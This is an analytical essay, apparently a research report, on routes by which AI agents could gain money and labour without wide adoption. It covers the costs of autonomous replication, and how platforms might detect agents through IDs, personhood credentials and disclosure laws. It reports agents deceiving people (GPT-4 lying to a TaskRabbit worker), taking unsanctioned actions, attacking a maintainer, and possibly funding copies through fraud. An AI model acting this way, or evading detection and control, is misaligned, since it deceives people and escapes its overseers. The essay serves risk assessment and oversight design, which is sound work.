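The table separates wide deployment of the system itself from general familiarity with AI agents. "Neither" means the route could have worked for a system hardly anyone used, in a market that had not adapted to AI.

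| Case | Legal identity and accounts | Capital | Human labour | Adoption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | The testers | The testers | The worker, and a researcher who operated the browser | Neither |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Clerks, painters and lab staff | Neither |
| Truth Terminal | Andy Ayrey | Marc Andreessen's grant and strangers' tokens | Ayrey | General familiarity |
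| The blogging agent that earned $50 in 79 days | Probably its operator | An unnamed sponsor | None reported | Neither on ordinary platforms |
| North Korean remote workers | Stolen and borrowed identities | North Korea | The workers and their paid helpers | Neither |
| RentAHuman | Mostly the agents' operators | Mostly the operators | The site's workers | General familiarity |
| AI Village fundraisers | AI Digest | AI Digest | Donors and, in 2025, viewers who gave advice | General familiarity |
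| Campaign to keep GPT-4o | The users' own accounts | None | A few thousand users | Wide deployment |

Hiring one person for one job needed the least adoption. TaskRabbit was already matching people with errands before language models could write a job post, and the painters who worked for Luna at Andon Market treated Luna like any other customer. Nobody would build or join a site like RentAHuman without having heard of AI agents, but an agent can reach the same kind of worker elsewhere.

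Freelancing needs an online labour market, but the market doesn't have to welcome AI. The earliest North Korean schemes in the court cases date from 2019 and relied on employers willing to hire people they had never met in person. Marketplaces built for AI agents brought the blogging agent no work. Wider use of AI may even make freelancing harder for agents, since it is already reducing the supply of small jobs.

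A campaign by attached users needs a very large user base. Wu's study of the GPT-4o protest covers 6,270 accounts. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as Lopez assumes, the study covers about one account for every 30,000 users. This ratio is crude because Wu did not count every protester and the number of users is a guess. But at roughly that rate, a chatbot with 100,000 users would have about three protesters.

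Public familiarity with AI does not always help an agent. The AI Village's fundraising probably suffered as the novelty wore off, and Truth Terminal benefited from being unusual. Agents that rely on curiosity may do best when people have heard of AI agents but rarely come across one.

### A threat model that starts without users

METR has long studied a scenario in which an AI system supports itself and spreads without anyone adopting it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call the underlying ability autonomous replication and adaptation. A system has this ability to the extent that it can do the following by itself:

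- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money into more computing power;
- install its own weights on new machines and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

The definition does not require the system to break out of its developer's computers, because somebody else might leak or steal the weights. The main worry is that there could be thousands or millions of copies, which could pay for still more. At that scale, even crude methods such as blackmail, or paying people to commit crimes, could do serious harm.

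In the 2023 tests, four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude attempted 12 tasks that METR considered easier than replication in the real world, and completed only the easiest. The testers had to give the agents much of what an unsponsored agent would lack, including cloud accounts, an email account and a debit card. On their own, the agents often failed even to sign up for email.

The tests are now old, and agents have improved a great deal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's 2024 work, says replication requires completing tasks that take people weeks. It reports that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks could reliably measure. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue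 frontier system would also have to obtain or recreate its own weights, and might need specialised equipment to run them.

METR has since studied whether agents could run inside AI companies without permission, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. An agent that managed this would pay no rent and need no customers, so it would hardly depend on commerce.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the path to independence into four levels. A Level 1 agent depends on a sponsor for its accounts, computing and means of payment. At Level 2 the agent covers its own costs, but a host can still stop it by closing an account, however much money the agent has. At Level 3 it starts new copies of itself faster than anyone shuts them down, and at Level 4 it can also rewrite its own methods when conditions change. Truth Terminal couldn't sign a transaction in October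 2024, which puts it at Level 1 with the other AI agents in the table, although the paper treats it as a partial example of a self-sovereign agent. The blogging agent tried to reach Level 2 and fell far short.

Level 3 is a strict threshold. If each copy starts new copies at rate s and others shut copies down at rate d, the expected number after time t is the starting number times e^((s − d)t). If a copy earns enough for another copy every eight months and lasts ten months on average, the population doubles in about 28 months. If copies last only six months on average, it halves about every 17 months. A fairly small change in income or in how quickly people respond can therefore determine whether the agents spread or die out.

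### What eight processors cost

How fast an agent can copy itself depends on its income and the price of computing. An agent that runs its own weights needs processors such as Nvidia's H100. Cloud companies often rent these in machines of eight, which can run many of the large models whose weights anyone can download. At $2 an hour each, eight H100s cost about $11,500 for 30 days. If the agent earns an average of $50 per job after fees and failures, it needs about 230 jobs in that time to pay the rent.

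That price is now near the bottom of the market. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), updated in November, reports that most single H100s rent for between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a median of about $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which advertises H100s at $2.73 and so has a reason to make rivals look expensive. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60, but for a group that mixes the H100 with cheaper chips such as the A100. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents increased by 40 percent as demand for AI rose sharply. A price of $3.39 therefore seems reasonable. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) provides a higher estimate, the prepaid rate at Amazon's cloud service.

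| Price per H100 per hour | Eight H100s for 30 days | Jobs needed at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $11,500 | 230 |
| $3.39 | $19,500 | 391 |
| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | $34,400 | 688 |

At the middle price, the agent has to do 13 jobs a day. A machine with eight H100s can work on several at once, so the workload is plausible. Finding the clients would be harder. On a $200 job with a 10 percent platform fee, the agent receives $180 if the client accepts the work. It needs about 109 such payments a month, whatever its success rate. To average $50 per job, it must satisfy 28 percent of its clients, which leaves about 280 dissatisfied clients every month. Even if it matched Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, it would leave about 155 dissatisfied. The agent could run Fable 5.2 on its own machine only if somebody had stolen the weights from Anthropic.

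The sum is also large for a freelancer. The agent would have to earn nearly $22,000 a month before fees, while the freelancers recruited for the Remote Labor Index had earned an average of about $23,000 in total on Upwork.

An agent whose only goal is to keep running could do so much more cheaply by paying for a model as it uses it. Qu and colleagues cite one model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $720 for 30 days, which 15 jobs at $50 would cover. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At $1 an hour, a week's computing costs $168, so that agent might just have covered that. But the figures come from its owner's LinkedIn post, and the earnings depended on a platform that could have stopped paying. Renting a model also makes an agent easier to stop, because it needs the provider to keep serving the model.

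Gray-zone income might support a few agents but is much less likely to support thousands. An agent would need about 1,300 paid jobs to rent one eight-processor machine for a year. Renting a thousand of these machines would take 1.3 million jobs, or about 60 percent of the 2.2 million projects that the data company Vollna counted on Upwork in 2025. Other platforms would provide more work, but so many new sellers would push prices down. The agents would start taking jobs from each other long before there were millions of them.

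Fraud has more room for growth. *Small models, big threats* (2026) cites losses of $2.9 billion in 2023 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers to obtain payments. One percent of that, $29 million, would rent about 124 eight-processor machines for a year. Covering the same rent by freelancing would take about 160,000 paid jobs. This comparison overstates what the criminals would keep, because banks recover some of the victims' losses and accomplices take a share. The paper's case study also has the AI handle only the correspondence, and assumes that an attacker already controls the email accounts.

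The argument that agents could replicate on a large scale therefore depends mainly on crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady income might drift towards illegal work because it pays better. The threat is much smaller if agents are limited to trade that looks lawful. An agent that sold software to thousands of customers, or traded well on financial markets, might still escape the limit on freelance jobs, but none of the cases in the table did either.

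### Whether institutions can refuse

Narayanan and Kapoor would look for the danger in deployment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society over decades because new methods have to become useful products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. They expect people to keep most of the control and to spend more of their jobs supervising AI. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems are external, so a system can't remove them by improving itself. For example, a bank can refuse an account and a hospital can refuse to let software prescribe drugs, however capable the software is.

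They also warn against treating access as adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. The GPT-4o protest fits this distinction, since it came from people who relied on the model, a much smaller group than those who had access to it.

On this view, an agent with a payment card has very little power. It can buy candles or hire painters because a company has authorised it to, and the company can cancel the card. Andon Labs supervised Luna in this way by capping the agent's spending and handling the staff's contracts.

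In some cases one willing person was enough, which counts against part of this argument. Ayrey held Truth Terminal's money without asking an institution for permission, and the TaskRabbit worker needed no policy on AI. In the North Korean schemes, helpers lent their names for a few thousand dollars, and dozens of employers hired workers they would have refused had they known who they were. An institution can't refuse an agent it doesn't recognise, so if an agent can borrow a person's identity, the decision to give it access may fall to whoever in the country is least careful or most in need of money.

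Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that small sums and single errands are not power. The worker solved one CAPTCHA. The AI Village's best fundraiser brought in $1,984 for charity, and Andon Market lost money. Even the five North Korean schemes in the court cases, with a state behind them, earned only about $27 million over seven years. An agent would need many such successes to have much influence, and each one depends on another person or business agreeing.

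This reply works well for money but less well for errands, because the value of an errand does not depend on its price. A courier who delivers a dangerous package might charge $30, and a helper who opens one account may make a dozen other transactions possible. One success could be enough for that kind of harm. But the agent would still need the package and a plan, and most of the difficulty is in getting those rather than in hiring the courier.

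In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They rest their case about deliberate misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on resilience, which means spreading defences across society. For fraud by an AI agent, those defences would include banks that check unusual payments. So their argument about slow diffusion was not meant to rule out fraud-based replication, which they would answer with better defences.

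Their guide also repeats a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment is only weak evidence against this, because giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly goes against a person's interests.

The two sides also disagree about supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is not especially hard to control AI systems without first giving them the right goals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control would be sufficient. The commercial cases offer only modest evidence. Andon Labs could stop Luna at any time, but it was slow to notice that Luna was ignoring its own staff handbook. That mistake was harmless, so it is better evidence of how much attention supervision takes than of whether control can work.

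Institutions may also be less willing to refuse an AI system when refusing would put them at a disadvantage. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers AI systems in military command, logistics and intelligence, where a badly aligned system could gain both information and control through its deployment. The paper argues that a long war makes delay more harmful and could push governments to accept weaker safeguards, though it leaves open whether such wars add much to the pressure from ordinary competition over AI. An agent that runs a country's military logistics has power that no freelance agent could buy, and it has that power because people adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how AI gets power in this case, but they may be too confident that institutions will be careful with it.

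### From one success to many

Hiring people is threshold-triggered at small scale. An agent can probably get one errand done once it can write a convincing message and has money to spend, and the 2023 test suggests that models were already close to this. Hiring on a large scale requires more funded accounts, more workers, and more clients or platforms that tolerate the arrangement. Early clients filled at most a few hundred places on RentAHuman, which is far from large-scale hiring.

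Freelancing follows a similar pattern. An agent whose success rate is below a certain threshold loses money on every job, while one above it may support itself. Above that threshold, total income depends on how many jobs exist and how many clients will hire an unknown seller. The arithmetic suggests that the best models have recently reached the threshold for cheap, standard work, but no verified case confirms this, and the blogging agent's results suggest otherwise.

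The table gives much less reason to expect a sudden change in shops. Andon Market showed that an agent can open a shop with a sponsor's money, but not that it can keep one open without a sponsor. If companies start routinely using agents to run shops, the risk that one of the agents exceeds its instructions will grow with the number of shops.

Campaigns by users scale with adoption from the start, because they draw on people who already use the system. It is harder to say whether finding one devoted helper does too. A system with millions of users is more likely to have such a person among them, but Truth Terminal had one, its maker, before it had any audience. The record contains no well-documented case of an agent winning over a stranger and keeping their unpaid help for months.

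There is also too little evidence on how an unsponsored agent would get its first account and its first money. Qu and colleagues argue that government and platform controls would make self-sovereign agents rarer but not prevent them, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. That is possible, but they concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They also expect early versions to share a wallet with their developers, who would want part of the profit. If so, the first agents to support themselves will probably still have a developer who can be asked to turn them off.

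## How detectable each route is

A developer can turn off an agent only after somebody has noticed it and traced it to that developer. Investigators have to establish three separate things: whether an AI is acting, who its principal is, and whether that principal authorised its actions. The client in Hamburg might guess from a very fast delivery that software had translated her manual, but she still wouldn't know whom the software worked for or where the fees went.

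### What people found out

| Case | That an AI was acting | Who the principal was | Whether the purpose was authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market and the AI Village | The sponsors announced it | The sponsors announced it | The sponsors set the purpose |
| Truth Terminal | Public from the start | Ayrey said that he controlled the wallets, after money had arrived | Known only from Ayrey's account |
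| RentAHuman's job posts | Two researchers found signs of software behind a third of posts, within three weeks of the launch | Reporters traced a few posters | Mostly unknown |
| The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer | The agent said so | An anonymous operator came forward later | The operator denied ordering the attack |
| The UK AI Security Institute's test | The institute knew | The institute | The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions |
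| North Korean remote workers | The workers were human, though some relied on AI | Investigators found out, after three to seven years in the prosecuted schemes | The same investigators |

Most of the experiments were openly run by AI, so they provide little evidence about detection. Only a few people dealt with an agent without being told it was one. The TaskRabbit worker asked if it was a robot, and it lied. Luna admitted to being an AI after a remark from a job applicant. Zenn suspended the blogging agent, possibly because it recognised that the author was automated, but never gave a reason.

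No outsider in these cases worked out an AI agent's purpose. The information about authorisation comes from sponsors, an operator's unverified denial and the records of a test. Outsiders established both the principal and the purpose only in the North Korean schemes, where investigators could examine seized laptops and bank accounts.

The company that serves the model is often better placed to detect these routes than a customer or a platform, because it may have the owner's instructions and can compare them with what the agent did. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its own machine has no such company watching it.

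### Telling an agent from a person

Most research on detection deals only with whether an AI is acting. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. They ran seven browsing agents through these tasks, with 1,000 trials per agent, and recruited 56 students to do the same tasks. Technical details of the browser were of limited use because several agents shared them. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from each other. A program trained on these differences detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by the internet company Cloudflare detected one.

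Older methods do badly partly because they sort visitors into only two groups, humans and bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three programs that do this, and they mistook 30 to 39 percent of AI agents for humans. The researchers closed this detection gap by adding a third category for AI agents.

There is less evidence on how often such programs mistake people for agents. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, including about 109 human sessions. Even if their program had classified all of these correctly, its true rate of false alarms could plausibly be almost 3 percent. The students also came from one university, and a platform's users vary much more in age, equipment and typing.

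Asking about AI use is sometimes enough to detect an agent. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested commercial browsing agents in February 2026 by having them fill in a survey that asked about the use of AI. Anthropic's agent named itself correctly 33 times, claimed to be ChatGPT once and denied using AI once. An agent with a reason to conceal itself might lie, as GPT-4 did when a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot.

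These methods don't identify the principal. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the model driving an agent from the agent's actions, but two agents with the same model can have different owners. The methods also need a website that can monitor its visitors' behavior, such as mouse movements, so they don't cover Luna's phone calls to find painters or emails with suppliers.

### Finding a hundred agents among a million accounts

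Suppose a gig platform has 1,000,000 accounts. Authorised agents hold 100,000 of them, agents without an accountable principal hold 100, and people hold the other 899,900. The platform is looking for the 100 agents without an accountable principal, using a test for automation that catches 95 percent of all agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of people. The test flags 95,000 authorised agents, 8,999 people and 95 agents without an accountable principal. Those 95 make up 0.09 percent of the 104,094 flagged accounts.

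| Authorised agents on the platform | Accounts flagged | Share that the platform is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,034 | 0.86% |
| 100,000 | 104,094 | 0.09% |
| 100,000, all registered and set aside | 9,094 | 1.04% |

A better test for detecting agents would hardly help in the middle row. A perfect one would flag 100,100 accounts, and still only 0.1 percent of them would be run by illegitimate agents, because almost every agent on the platform is there legitimately.

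At ten minutes each, checking 104,094 accounts would take one person about 17,300 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work. Setting aside the registered agents would cut that to about 1,500 hours, which is less than a year. Ten minutes is probably too short, though, because the reviewer has to find out whom an agent works for and what its income is for.

Once the platform sets registered agents aside, 99 percent of the flagged accounts belong to people, and false alarms become the main problem. If the test wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people, the share of flagged accounts that belong to agents would rise to 9.5 percent. At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, which the *FP-Agent* experiment can't rule out, that share would fall to about 0.35 percent.

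A platform can also look for abuse instead of automation. Mehta and Deshkumar tried screening rules of this kind on RentAHuman's job posts. This approach avoids flagging the many harmless agents, but it would miss an agent that sells good translations and spends the fees on server time.

### Identifiers for agents

To separate authorised agents from others, a platform needs a way to recognise them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance (roughly, a single chat session) of an AI system. Each ID would contain a unique string and include or link to information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents and the IDs of any agents it had started. In one example, a user's agent directs several others to make scam calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

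Whoever receives an ID needs to know that nobody has altered it, that its claimed author issued it and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing encryption and digital signatures could do much of this verification. They can't show that the information in the ID is accurate, and an ID doesn't show that the principal approved a particular purchase. Chan and colleagues also suggest that only government authorities might be allowed to see the user's identity. A client could then check that an agent has a principal without learning who the principal is.

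*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes a similar identifier that could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* distinguishes local identifiers, which mean something only within one service, from global ones, which other services can look up. An ordinary account number on a gig platform is local, so if one platform bans an agent, the next gets no warning.

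Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for large payments and for services through which an agent can contact people, such as telephone companies and crowdwork sites. They recommend limited trials. They think services should still admit agents without an ID but could limit how much those agents do.

No general ID of this kind appears to be in wide use. The closest thing on the web is Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot cryptographically sign part of each request it sends to a website. Wang and colleagues report that bot-detection companies have begun to implement it. A signature can identify the bot that sent a request but not, by itself, the customer the bot is working for.

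Payment networks have a commercial reason to go further, because they want agents to shop. Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the protocol gives merchants a cryptographic way to recognise agents Visa has approved. In July 2026 Payment Expert (2026) quoted a Visa representative as saying that "a couple of marquee merchants" in Europe had fully integrated it. Cloudflare and Akamai, which run much of the infrastructure behind large websites, support the protocol, and Barclays and BBVA have joined Visa's related Agent Ready programme.

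A merchant that uses the protocol learns that Visa vouches for the agent, but not why the agent wants the goods. The protocol is meant for agents that buy, so it might help a wholesaler recognise an order from an agent like Luna, but it wouldn't help a client find out who is behind a freelance account.

### Proof that a person exists

Another approach is to have people prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that would let people do this on a website without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential.

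In the example above, if 90 percent of the people on the platform presented one of these credentials and the platform excluded them, the test would wrongly flag about 900 people instead of 8,999. If the authorised agents were also registered, about 9.5 percent of the flagged accounts would be the ones the platform was looking for.

The credential shows that a person obtained it, but not that the same person is doing the work. In the North Korean schemes, Americans lent their full identities, and people might lend an anonymous credential more readily because doing so exposes them to less risk. Because the credential is anonymous, it also wouldn't lead an investigator to the principal.

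World ID, which scans people's irises, is the best-known system of this kind. Gig platforms still rely mainly on ordinary identity checks. These checks give the platform the name of a person it can pursue, but they intrude on users' privacy more than World ID does.

### Duties to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act doesn't use the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out in a comment on the draft guidance. But the European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

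The duty to name the principal goes further than the American laws described below and the wording of Article 50, which mentions only the AI. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court might not uphold the duty.

An agent that recruits baristas in Stockholm, as Mona did before the duty applied, would now have to tell applicants at first contact that it is an AI. It couldn't just call itself an "assistant", and it would have to answer truthfully if an applicant asked. The translator in Lisbon would have no such duty if she properly reviewed the agent's messages and sent them herself. The guidelines also suggest that agents could prove who they are with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, which would be a step towards the kind of ID that Chan and colleagues describe.

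The duty falls on providers, including a company that builds an agent for its own use. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) adds that open-source systems are not exempt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A large AI company may comply to avoid such a fine, but if an agent has no accountable principal, the authorities have nobody to fine except, perhaps, the developer of the software it runs on.

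American law varies by state. Eichen and Leong, in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Their list leaves out Maine and Utah, which also require some disclosure, so the total depends on what counts as a chatbot law. The rules closest to ordinary commerce are these:

- Maine: under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025), anyone who uses a chatbot in trade with consumers must tell them it isn't human if a reasonable consumer might think it was.
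- New Jersey: DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that bots used to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate must be disclosed at the start.
- Utah: in ordinary sales, a business has to disclose its AI if a consumer clearly asks, according to Mondaq's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency To Risk Management*.
- California: an existing law applies only to people who intend to mislead others about a bot in order to deceive them. From January 2027, another will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose customer-service bots that people could mistake for humans, as Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) explains.

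These laws mainly protect people who are buying something. Maine's law probably wouldn't cover Luna not telling some job applicants that it was an AI, because applicants aren't acting as consumers. Andon Market is far too small to fall under California's new law. A worker on RentAHuman would have similar difficulty relying on these laws.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases in November 2026. A few states have sued or are considering action over AI agents that intruded into other organisations' websites. These states have generally relied on broader consumer protection law, which doesn't depend on whether the agent identified itself.

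### What a missing identifier tells you

The main objection to all these schemes is that they bind only those who comply. Wang and colleagues make this point about self-identification on the web, which is voluntary, so a malicious operator can ignore it. Careful owners will register agents that were never a danger, but that leaves out the agents that keep the fees they earn, which carry no ID.

Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs with HTTPS, the standard for secure websites. No central authority forced websites to adopt HTTPS, but browsers and search engines favoured sites that had it, and browsers began to warn users about the rest. Once most sites had a certificate, a missing one became a reason for caution. The comparison suggests that if most agents carry an ID, the lack of one is informative, even when the agent without it has cooperated with nobody.

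The example in the table shows how well this works if the platform sets aside every agent with an ID and none of the 100 agents it is looking for has one.

| Authorised agents with an ID | Share sought, if the test never flags people | Share sought, if it flags 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.99% | 0.51% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 0.95% |
| All | 100% | 1.04% |

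The middle column supports the reply, but the gain comes only when nearly all authorised agents carry an ID. When half of them do, the platform learns very little from a missing ID. Even at 90 percent, only about one in a hundred agents without an ID is the kind the platform wants to find.

The right-hand column shows where the comparison with HTTPS fails. Any website can have a certificate, but people don't carry agent IDs, so an agent without one looks like a person. A missing ID is most useful as a signal on a programmatic channel that requires everyone to register, because the platform doesn't have to tell agents from people there. Upwork's connection for outside agents already ties each agent to a named user's account. On its ordinary website, a platform also needs a very accurate test or some proof of personhood.

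An agent could also carry an ID that leads to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that owners could lend IDs, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that others could steal them. A borrowed ID would remove the agent from the flagged accounts, but it would give investigators a person to question if something went wrong. People may hesitate to lend an ID because doing so could ruin their reputation.

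Strict requirements would harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues worry that people who run their own agents could lose access to services unless they can easily get an ID, and that too much trust in IDs could lead to false accusations. The 8,999 people flagged in the example give some idea of how many people false accusations could affect. If the platform suspended every flagged account until its owner replied, it would interrupt the work of about 95 innocent people for each agent it stopped.

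### Whether wider adoption helps

In the example, detection gets harder before it gets easier. As the number of authorised agents grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of flagged accounts worth finding falls from 0.86 to 0.09 percent. Full registration raises it to 1.04 percent, only slightly above where it started. That recovery depends on platforms requiring IDs and owners obtaining them, which may not happen even as the number of agents grows. The harder phase has probably begun, because Visa's protocol is still new to European merchants and no general agent ID is in wide use.

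Freelancing fits this pattern best, because the agent's work and messages pass through a platform with many similar sellers. A shop fits it much less well. Its lease, permits and bank account are in somebody's name however common AI managers become, and the staff soon learn who gives the orders. An outsider would still struggle to discover that the named owner has stopped making decisions.

When an agent hires someone through a platform, the worker sees little more than a job post, but the platform can see where the money came from. As more agents hire people, workers may question odd requests less, because getting them from a program will no longer seem strange. The platform can offset this by checking who funds each job, but no platform is involved when an agent hires a worker by email and pays them directly.

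Persuasion without pay is the hardest route to detect from outside, because there may be no payment to trace and no marketplace to require an ID. Identifiers would also help least here. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o already knew it was an AI and which company ran it, but they couldn't tell from that whether it had sought their help.
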